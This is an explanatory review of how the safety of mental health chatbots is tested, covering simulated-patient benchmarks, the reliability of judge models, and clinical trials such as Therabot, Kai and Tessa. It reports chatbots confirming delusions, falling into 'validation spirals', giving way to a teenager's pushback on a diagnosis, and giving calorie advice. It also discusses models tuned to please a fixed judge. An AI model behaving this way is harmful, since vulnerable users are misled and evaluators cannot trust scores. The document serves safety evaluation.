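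| Scoring | Patient's inner state and later life, plus judge models | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from 1 to 10 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 22 criteria |
| Systems tested | GPT-5 (gpt-5-chat-latest) with two sets of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Character.AI's "Psychologist", a deliberately harmful chatbot, a booklet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 70B | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon, Grok 4.5 and 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 (two settings), Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Large 4, GLM 5.3, MiniMax M3, MiMo v2.6 Pro |

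### Patients with an inner state

Steenstra and colleagues tracked ten aspects of each patient's state of mind, such as hopelessness and craving, on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a patient believes he is beyond help, and the chatbot suggests that he give up alcohol completely. The model playing him first interprets the suggestion, based on his beliefs, as an impossible demand. It raises his hopelessness from 4 to 5, notes why, and chooses how he will cope with the feeling. Then it writes his reply, "Easier said than done." After each session, a language model writes his diary for the following week and decides whether he relapsed, quit treatment, attempted suicide or had any of seven other adverse outcomes.

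Each system treated 30 simulated patients. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many of the simulated patients dropped out or died between sessions. All 30 patients of the deliberately harmful chatbot left after one session, so the simulation distinguishes a terrible therapist from an ordinary one.

| System | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
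| GPT-5, minimal instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, therapy instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5, therapy instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The therapy instructions described motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change. When given these instructions, GPT-5 checked for danger more often, but its simulated patients had many more adverse outcomes. A developer would want to investigate that increase before release.

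These counts are not reliable estimates of real-world rates, though. Four of the 30 simulated patients who got the booklet died by suicide within four weeks. At the general US rate, about one person in 100,000 would die by suicide in that time. People with alcohol use disorder are at higher risk than average, but not thousands of times higher. The most likely explanation is that the researchers asked a language model to choose plausible adverse events from a list, and it chose them far too often.

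### Vulnerable users and persistent teenagers

The vulnerabilities in SIM-VAIL are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The intents include having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan and relying on the chatbot emotionally. Weilnhammer and colleagues also told the model playing the user to steer the conversation towards a safety failure while staying in character. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users with mania or psychosis.

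Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02, where 1 is none and 10 is clearly harmful), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, and another Claude model was the judge. When GPT-5 took both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test. In a separate check, models judged their own replies more leniently than other judges did.

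Mock and colleagues isolated the effect of a simulated teenager pushing back when a chatbot refused a request. They copied the conversation at the refusal, then had the teenager accept it in one copy and push back in another. Pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing a mental illness and 9.7 for personal advice about medication. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. The model declined to diagnose, but five messages later it agreed that PTSD was likely.

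Those increases come from conversations in which the chatbot had no added instructions. In a second set, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first and avoid fostering emotional dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without the instructions, rates for individual models ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

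These percentages reflect strict scoring. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so the figures are not the share of conversations that went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is a concern given what SIM-VAIL found about judges scoring their own replies.

### Why the last message is not enough

Many safety tests score a single reply, often the last. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that these tests therefore miss how harm develops. In the reported cases of delusion and suicide, harm typically developed over days, weeks or months. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in California in April 2025 had spent months talking to ChatGPT, with more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Some harms can develop without any unsafe message. A user may receive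 only replies that look kind and still sleep less, stop seeing friends and think about little except the chatbot.

Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. One chatbot agrees with him for 11 replies, then refuses to continue in its twelfth, when he mentions revenge. Another gently questions the belief from the start, but its twelfth reply is clumsy. A test that scored only the twelfth reply would rate the first chatbot higher, even though it had confirmed his delusion 11 times. The refusal may also do harm, since abrupt endings in psychotherapy tend to be associated with worse outcomes, as Morrin notes.

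Psychosis-bench tests chatbots with 12-turn scenarios. A judge model scores whether the chatbot grounds the user in reality (0), goes along with a delusion (1) or amplifies it (2). It separately scores whether the chatbot refuses, enables or reinforces harmful plans, and records when the chatbot offers help. A developer can then see where a conversation began to go wrong.

SIM-VAIL provides some direct evidence that one bad reply from a chatbot makes later ones worse. Chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, but part of that must be because the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore took the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were less concerning than in the original conversation by about 0.4 points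 on average, which is a modest effect.

Scoring only the last message is a problem, but evaluators can avoid it by scoring either every message or the whole transcript at once. In SIM-VAIL, a conversation's average score across turns correlated closely (0.87) with the score from a judge that read the whole transcript at once.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) shows that simulated conversations can reveal failures that single-message tests miss. The study tested three open-source mental health chatbots, MentalLaMA-13B, Mental Health Mistral-7B and ChatCounselor, which had offered suitable crisis resources in response to 85 to 92% of direct statements about suicide. A search algorithm chose the simulated patient's next move, such as seeking validation or testing a boundary, and kept returning to lines of conversation that led to failures. This search found 67 distinct failures,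 compared with 29 when the moves were random. All three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that the patient revealed indirectly over several messages. The most common failure was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot sympathised with every hopeless remark, never offered another perspective, and left the patient more hopeless.

The total of 67 is probably too high, because about a quarter of the failures the detection software flagged on labelled examples were false alarms. The share may well be higher in the search, which selects for whatever the software flags, including its mistakes. But three practitioners who read examples of the validation spiral without being told what it was all found them concerning.

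Even tests that follow whole conversations are short. SIM-VAIL stops at ten exchanges, while Morrin points out that harmful spirals can last for hundreds. OpenAI has tested for suicide and self-harm risk over 40 turns, and found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation got longer. The October version was more stable. Developers could occasionally run very long simulations to check whether their short tests give the same ranking.

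### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what an interviewer can find out. Researchers usually check this part by asking clinicians whether the patients seem real. Nine professionals and students rated the patients in the alcohol study 3.77 out of 5 on average, although one complained of dialogue like "a dramatic Disney movie". In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors gave the simulated users 4.15 out of 5. Clinicians also approved of the simulated teenagers, but no teenagers checked them.

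It is unclear what a rating like this measures. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another simulation-based safety test, warns that there is no agreed standard of realism. Clinicians may compare simulated users with their own patients, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. This makes it hard to interpret the finding in the earlier *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) that simulated users could be too direct and forthcoming.

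Steenstra and colleagues also had their simulated patients fill in standard questionnaires. The answers closely matched the patients' profiles, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the researchers had told the model how hopeless each patient was, so the match mostly shows that the model followed instructions.

*The Average Patient* (2026) is a much tougher test because it compares simulated patients with real people. It had 17 models fill in questionnaires while playing patients, then compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. Two people who both score 18 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire can have quite different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have no appetite, while the other sleeps well but feels worthless and can't concentrate. The models gave nearly every patient at least a little of every symptom. Among respondents with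 fairly high scores, real people answered "not at all" to 10 to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. Real people also differed from each other three to nine times as much as patients played by the same model did.

In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, researchers told some students to feign an injury for money. Their pattern of answers was closer to that of students who were actually injured than any model's was.

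This sameness can make a bad system look good. An interviewing chatbot that reports every symptom in every patient gets full marks if the simulated patients all have every symptom. When the researchers gave the simulated patients real people's symptom profiles, that strategy was right about only 81% of symptoms, while a proper interviewing system was right about 96 to 98%. Real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews, so testers have good reason to use them.

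The study tested questionnaires and assessment interviews, not therapy. But a simulator that makes every patient average is unlikely to include the unusual users a chatbot might harm.

### Do judges agree with clinicians?

In SIM-VAIL, the judge model's scores correlated with individual doctors' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between the doctors' own ratings (0.41). Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is true, but it is a low standard. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist, and another 17 gave none.

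Psychiatrists don't necessarily agree any better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A judge model that reproduced their average rating might not reflect the judgment of any of the three.

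Agreement was better in SAFE-Teen, where clinicians had refined the criteria over 11 rounds. The judge matched the majority of three clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases where both the judge and the majority rated a reply, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance. The clinicians' overall agreement with one another was 0.55.

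Judge models can also be systematically wrong. An early judge in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* rated safety more leniently than clinicians did, and in *PatientAct* (2026) a judge model and human raters disagreed on how to rank methods of simulating patients. Judges do much better with flagrant cases. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had Grok 4 write deliberately safe and dangerous replies, the judge told them apart almost perfectly. A judge model is good enough to pick out the worst transcripts for clinicians to read, but a small difference between two chatbots' average scores may reflect little more than the judge's bias.

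### Has any score predicted harm?

None of these studies compared its scores with what later happened to real users. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) notes that research on mental health chatbots has mostly evaluated reply quality and patient outcomes separately.

Human actors have played standardised patients in clinical training for decades, but Steenstra and colleagues report that no study has shown that assessments using these actors can detect or predict deterioration or other harm caused by treatment. The evidence is sparse and mixed on whether therapists who do well in role-play get better results with clients.

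They see this as a reason to use simulated patients with an inner state, because an actor is only pretending and bad therapy does not really hurt them. But bad therapy does not hurt a character played by a language model either. The model raises a hopelessness score when its instructions and training lead it to, and nobody has checked whether real patients' hopelessness would rise at the same moments. Morrin adds that even a real transcript is a poor guide to someone's state of mind, since two people in very different states can write much the same thing. Morrin wants researchers to ask users about their certainty, agitation and sleep after conversations, and proposes linking transcripts to health records.

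To validate a simulation, researchers could use it to score chatbots and then check whether those with worse scores also had more users who deteriorated in trials. They would need a good number of chatbots, each with its own trial.

### Training to the test

A test with fixed questions is useful only while a chatbot's answers to them resemble its answers to everything else. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 of the many thousands of ways people hint at suicide, and a chatbot responds well to 70% of those 100 and 70% of the rest. If its developer then trains it on the 100 published examples, it might respond well to all of them but to perhaps 72% of the rest.

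Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Morrin and Weilnhammer and colleagues both warn that this applies to fixed sets of prompts. Such a set can stop being a good measure even if the developer doesn't cheat, because published prompts can end up in training data by accident.

SAFE-Teen shows a similar pattern with instructions instead of training. The added instructions told chatbots to avoid emotional dependence, one of the 22 criteria, and failures on that criterion fell from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Someone who looked only at emotional dependence would have greatly overestimated how much safer the chatbots had become.

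Simulations that generate new conversations each time are harder to memorise. But if a developer trains the chatbot with the same simulator and judge used to test it, the chatbot can learn to give the answers that judge scores highly. An independent tester should therefore keep some scenarios secret and use patient and judge models that the developer has not trained against.

### What a simulation can establish

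Simulated patients provide the most convincing evidence when a chatbot fails. If the chatbot encourages a plausible simulated patient to act on a delusion, a clinician can read the transcript and confirm that the reply was dangerous, even if that patient is unrepresentative of real users. That can be reason enough to hold back a release. A pass is much weaker evidence because a different simulated patient might have exposed a fault.

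Simulations are also well suited to comparing versions of a model. Developers can run the same patients against the old and new versions, and many of the simulator's errors will affect both equally. Searching for failures also takes little computing time. Each configuration in Chandra and colleagues took about four hours on a single processor. Where a model's reasoning is visible, developers can sometimes learn why it failed. In SAFE-Teen, the chatbots' reasoning often identified a risk but left out part of the response the situation called for, and the judge failed 58% of the replies that followed such reasoning.

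A simulation cannot give the rate of harm among users. For harm that follows from a bad reply, that rate is roughly

$$\sum_k w_k f_k h_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real conversations that are of type $k$, $f_k$ is the probability that the chatbot fails in them, and $h_k$ is the probability that such a failure harms the user. At best, a simulation measures $f_k$.

Suppose a chatbot fails in half of its conversations with manic users who are planning something risky, and in 1% of all others. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation would find a failure rate of about 25%. If only one real conversation in 1,000 is with such a user, the true failure rate is about 1%. If the share of failures that do harm, $h_k$, is between one in 10 and one in 10,000, then between one conversation in 1,000 and one in a million does harm. Running more simulations would not narrow that range,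 because researchers can learn $h_k$ only by studying people.

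## What have clinical trials of therapy chatbots shown about safety?

The best-known study of real people using a generative therapy chatbot is the Therabot trial, which Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list.

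For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day to chat. They could carry on without prompts for another four weeks, and the researchers measured everyone's symptoms at the end of each period. Only seven people dropped out. These are the main results, as reported in National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial:

| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
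|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 depression score, Therabot | 6.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 depression score, waiting list | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Therabot's advantage in anxiety (standard deviations) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Therabot's advantage in weight concerns (standard deviations) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported an average 51% reduction in depression among people given the chatbot, Therabot. People on the waiting list improved about half as much without it, so Therabot accounts for slightly less than half of its users' improvement.

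The spread of the scores allows a rough estimate of how many people got worse, which the averages don't show. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 3% of Therabot's users and 10% of people on the waiting list got worse by five points or more in the first four weeks. That would mean the chatbot prevented more deterioration than it caused. But a bell curve is least reliable at its extremes, where a few badly harmed users would be.

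The trial also left out some of the people a chatbot is most likely to harm. According to its registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, the researchers excluded anyone with active psychosis or bipolar disorder, or in treatment for active suicidality. In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania.

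Staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after the chatbot had sent them. They contacted participants to correct inappropriate replies. When the app detected suicidal thoughts, it also showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

### Did Therabot's users have adverse events?

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. The summary from the researchers' centre and the independent review both give these numbers. Yet *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a pilot study of another chatbot, says the trial "noted no adverse events".

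That description is misleading, because suicidal thoughts that staff have to act on would normally count as an adverse event, whatever their cause. Some participants may have had such thoughts before the trial, and many protocols would then record them only if they got worse. At most, "no adverse events" could mean that nobody traced a harm to Therabot. Someone who read only the later paper would not learn that staff had intervened 28 times.

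Neither number is a rate of harm. Staff were not reading messages from the waiting-list group, so nobody can tell whether the same people would have had more or fewer than 15 safety concerns without a chatbot.

Staff made 13 corrections to Therabot's replies. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all, so if Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected only about one reply in 2,000. But they made about one correction for every eight people given the chatbot. If a million people used it as heavily, staff would have to make more than 120,000 corrections and read roughly 250 million replies to find the ones that needed correcting.

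The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team of people ready to step in. Nobody knows what would have happened in those 28 cases without them. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent "is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

### Is Therabot as good as a therapist?

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, said the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial cannot establish that, because the researchers did not assign either group to a therapist. About a quarter of the participants were already in some kind of treatment outside the trial.

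The comparison depends on results from other trials, with other patients. Suppose people in a trial of face-to-face therapy also improve by eight points, but people on its waiting list improve by only two. The therapy has then added six points, against fewer than four for Therabot, although the total improvement is the same. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, but these ratings measure how they felt about the chatbot and provide little evidence about whether a therapist would have noticed a danger that Therabot missed.

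*Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter in MindSite News from the chair of a psychotherapists' advocacy group, objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the control group, which was on a waiting list, did nothing. The second objection is fair, though a waiting list is a reasonable choice for a first trial, and many people who turn to chatbots have no therapist. Heinz and colleagues' own centre calls in its summary for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

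### A trial that included human therapy

A larger trial has since compared a chatbot with group therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues studied 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025. They assigned 336 to an AI platform called Kai, 331 to weekly group therapy led by psychologists, and 328 to a waiting list. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with a follow-up three months later. At the end of treatment, Kai's users scored about two points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than either other group. They also did better than the waiting list on depression, but no better on post-traumatic symptoms.

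The same team's second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the average scores behind these differences for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai's users. In group therapy it rose from 7.5 to 8.7, almost exactly as it did on the waiting list. Kai therefore outperformed a therapy that did nothing for anxiety in these students, which is a low standard, and the result is little evidence of how Kai compares with individual therapy.

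The recorded harms are few. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events, and brief increases in distress in four of Kai's users and five people in group therapy. But those five cannot account for the rise in the therapy group's average anxiety, which was more than one point. Even if each of them had gone from the lowest possible score to the highest, the average would have risen by only about a third of a point. The adverse event count therefore left out most of the worsening that the questionnaires detected, and it may have left out some among Kai's users too.

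The count would also have missed any delay in getting other care. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, though some of them may simply have recovered. Dolan also notes that the study's lead author is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the platform.

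*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms in Young Adults* reports another trial, which compared a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 with online therapy from humans. The researchers allowed access to the chatbot only during scheduled sessions, to keep the timing of the two treatments similar. Because nobody could chat for hours or in the middle of the night, the trial could not detect harms from unlimited use.

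### Comparing one chatbot with another

Trials that compare two chatbots can help isolate what a language model adds. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a two-week trial of two versions of Woebot, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues began in October 2023. A language model wrote some of the replies for 81 adults, and 79 others got the scripted version. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind that they attributed to the product. But the trial was too small to compare the groups statistically, and the researchers did not follow participants after the two weeks.

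Staff later read all 2,207 generated replies and found that none broke the rules they had set, which banned diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers. This shows only that the model avoided the faults the team had thought of. For example, when a user said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this undesired behaviour but had to pass it because no rule covered it.

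The model also had little opportunity to do harm, because software intercepted messages that suggested danger and checked each of the model's replies before the user saw it. The result is encouraging for chatbots built like this one, but it doesn't apply to chatbots without these controls.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built system with a general-purpose one. They recruited 185 adults and analyzed data from 147. For three weeks, 44 of these were to use ChatMind, an app for solution-focused therapy, 60 were to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, and 43 got neither. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than without treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance.

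The researchers report no adverse events in any group. This is very weak evidence of safety because so many of the 147 participants did not complete the study. The paper gives two different counts of those who did, 92 and 71.

Trials in clinics also lose participants. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention and Support Tool* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for state-funded therapy in London. The researchers screened 2,161 patients but randomised only 76, and lost touch with 30 of those within 12 weeks. Average changes in depression were almost the same with and without Wysa.

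### Looking harder for harm

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* provides a better count of harms. Its researchers asked participants to report any physical or mental health problem, whether or not they thought the app had caused it, and checked the reports every week. About 37% of the 322 people with the app reported at least one problem, as did 38% of the 209 in the control group. None of the events was serious. People with the app reported 190 events, and only one report mentioned the app negatively, because it had not relieved stress at work.

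In the Kai trial, by contrast, about 1% of the chatbot's users had a recorded adverse event. The rate in the CBT trial was about 30 times as high, probably because its researchers asked about events of every kind, including infections and family arguments. They asked both groups, and their result is the most reassuring of these comparisons, although the difference between the groups is uncertain. The app could have prevented events in about 10 of every 100 users or caused them in about 7.

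At the other extreme, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety*, followed 305 users of Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash for ten weeks with no comparison group. Depression scores fell by about 0.8 standard deviations in the first six weeks. Psychological debriefing looked even more beneficial in studies without a comparison group, but the benefit almost vanished in randomised trials.

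The claim of safety in the title rests largely on 76 sessions, about 1% of the total, that software flagged as risky. A clinician reviewed each one and confirmed that the user had received details of a crisis line or emergency service. This is good evidence that Ash responds when its software detects a risk. Clinicians would have to read a random sample of the roughly 7,400 other sessions to find out how often the software misses one.

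The way the researchers chose participants could also have caused them to miss harm. They started with 1,808 user records and included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire. A user who felt worse after three days and deleted the app would not be in the study. Two of the four authors worked for Slingshot AI.

### What the trials have in common

| Chatbot | Participants and treatment | People excluded | Monitoring | Recorded harm |
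|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210, four weeks plus four without prompts | Active suicidality, bipolar disorder, psychosis | Staff checked every reply after sending | 15 safety interventions, 13 corrections |
| Generative Woebot | 160, two weeks | Suicidal plans or intent, attempt in past year | Filters, plus staff tracking adverse events | None serious or device-related |
| Kai | 995, 12 weeks | Severe psychiatric disorder, current psychotherapy | Clinicians reviewed flagged messages | None serious, brief distress in 4 of 336 users |
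| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147, three weeks | Current psychiatric treatment | Automatic safeguards | None reported |
| Ash | 305, ten weeks including follow-up | Psychosis, severe addiction, active suicidal thoughts | Clinicians reviewed flagged sessions | 76 flagged sessions |

Studies like these would likely find few serious events even if the products occasionally cause them. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 would probably not have occurred among the 336 people who used Kai.

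The studies are also short. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion among university students*, a 2026 review, found that treatment in the student trials it covered lasted from about seven days to 16 weeks. Some of the deaths and delusions that have raised concern about general-purpose chatbots came after months of escalating conversation.

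Researchers have good reason to exclude people who may be about to attempt suicide, since giving them an untested product would be unethical. But anyone can download a chatbot from an app store, and users may not mention a diagnosis. The trials support using these products for people with mild or moderate symptoms much more than for the people excluded.

Human monitoring protects participants, but it also means that the trial tests the chatbot and the monitoring together. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of users triggered a safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. A company can reasonably rely on the trial only if it keeps such a team after launch, because the chatbot has not been tested without one. Kai's makers say that their team is available around the clock, according to EurekAlert!.

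### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is the clearest example of a product that changed after its trial. Researchers in the United States designed it as a scripted programme, and few therapy chatbots had better evidence. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. Over six months, Tessa's users became slightly less concerned about their weight and shape than the women on the waiting list, and they had lower odds of developing an eating disorder.

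The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered Tessa to the public. In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its telephone helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot. Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, reported that it encouraged her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself weekly. NEDA took it offline soon after she published its responses.

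NPR reported the following month that Cass, the company running Tessa, had added generative AI to the chatbot. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA said that nobody had told it and that it would not have approved.

Advice to count calories is ordinary for someone who wants to lose weight but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell recognised the danger because of her history, but a teenager in the early stages of the illness might have followed the advice and told no one.

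The trial tested the script, and this does not cast doubt on its results. But none of its 700 participants had used the new feature, so the results could not show whether that feature was safe.

### Evidence belongs to the version tested

Chatbots can change much faster than researchers can test them. The generative Woebot relied mainly on text-davinci-003. OpenAI withdrew that model from its own service in January 2024, about two months after the trial ended and 16 months before Campellone and colleagues published the results. A developer who wanted to release the same product would have needed a different model. The model can also change during a trial. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, participants in the ChatGPT group used GPT-4o until they reached their message limit, when the app switched them to a smaller model.

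A product's name is a poor guide to how it will behave, because different versions can share the name. An early version of Therabot answered as if it were depressed itself. The version in the trial came from the same laboratory, but how one version behaved is not good evidence of how the other will.

A chatbot's version also includes more than its model. Before the study, Hull and colleagues sent Ash's underlying model ten test messages about problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, 100 times each. About 12% of the replies failed, and a separate filter blocked all of those. If Slingshot AI loosened that filter, Ash could become much more dangerous without any change to the model. Changes to the hidden instructions or the staff who review alerts could matter just as much.

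New capabilities can make a chatbot less safe. Tessa was able to give diet advice because it had gained the ability to answer new questions. Results from older models may therefore be too optimistic about the safety of newer ones, even if, as a developer might object, newer models often perform better on average.

Requiring a new trial after every change would be a mistake because it would discourage companies from fixing faults quickly. A new crisis line number needs only a check that it works. Replacing the language model can alter every reply, so companies that do this should treat the old trial as evidence about a related product and test the new version before relying on the old trial's results.

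## How many people must be studied before a rare harm can be ruled out?

A trial of exactly the version that a company intends to release can still miss a serious harm, simply because too few people took part. If the chatbot harms a proportion $p$ of its users, each user has a $1-p$ chance of escaping, and the chance that all $n$ users in a trial escape is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask how high $p$ could be before a trial would have only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

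$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

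If a harm never occurred among 106 users, the number who got the chatbot in the Therabot trial, the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well would be 3/106, or about 2.8%. The harm could still affect 28,000 people in a million, though the true rate could also be zero. With no cases among the 336 people who used Kai, the upper limit would be about 0.9%. To show with the same confidence that a harm affects fewer than one user in 50,000, researchers would need 150,000 users and no cases.

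The rule also assumes that researchers would have noticed every case. When a study finds no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many people and for how long. If researchers would have noticed only half the cases, the upper limit doubles, to nearly 6% for 106 users.

Drug regulators accept much of this uncertainty. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the rate over a year could still be 3%. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

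### Harms that also happen without a chatbot

A large enough trial of a perfectly safe chatbot will still include some suicide attempts and psychotic episodes. Researchers faced the same problem when planning a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group.

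With two groups, the question becomes how many people researchers need to tell a real difference from chance. If $p_0$ is the rate without the chatbot and $p_1$ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a harmless chatbot would have a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference in either direction. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so one trial in five would miss a real difference of the size the researchers were looking for.

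If a chatbot doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 23,500 people per group. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it gives about 235,000. Either trial would have about 24 expected cases in the comparison group and 47 among chatbot users, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases. Smaller increases require much larger trials, and detecting a 50% increase in the 1-in-1,000 risk would require about 78,000 people per group.

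A difference that isn't statistically significant does not rule out harm either. If both groups in one of these trials had 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks would run from about 0.6 to 1.8, which would rule out a doubling of the risk but not a 70% increase.

### How common are the worst outcomes?

Three sources help to place real outcomes on this scale. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 drug trials with 99,231 participants. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial among American outpatients with recent, frequent suicidal thoughts. Jongsma and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis gives a pooled rate of about 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year.

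| Outcome | Population and period | Base rate | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
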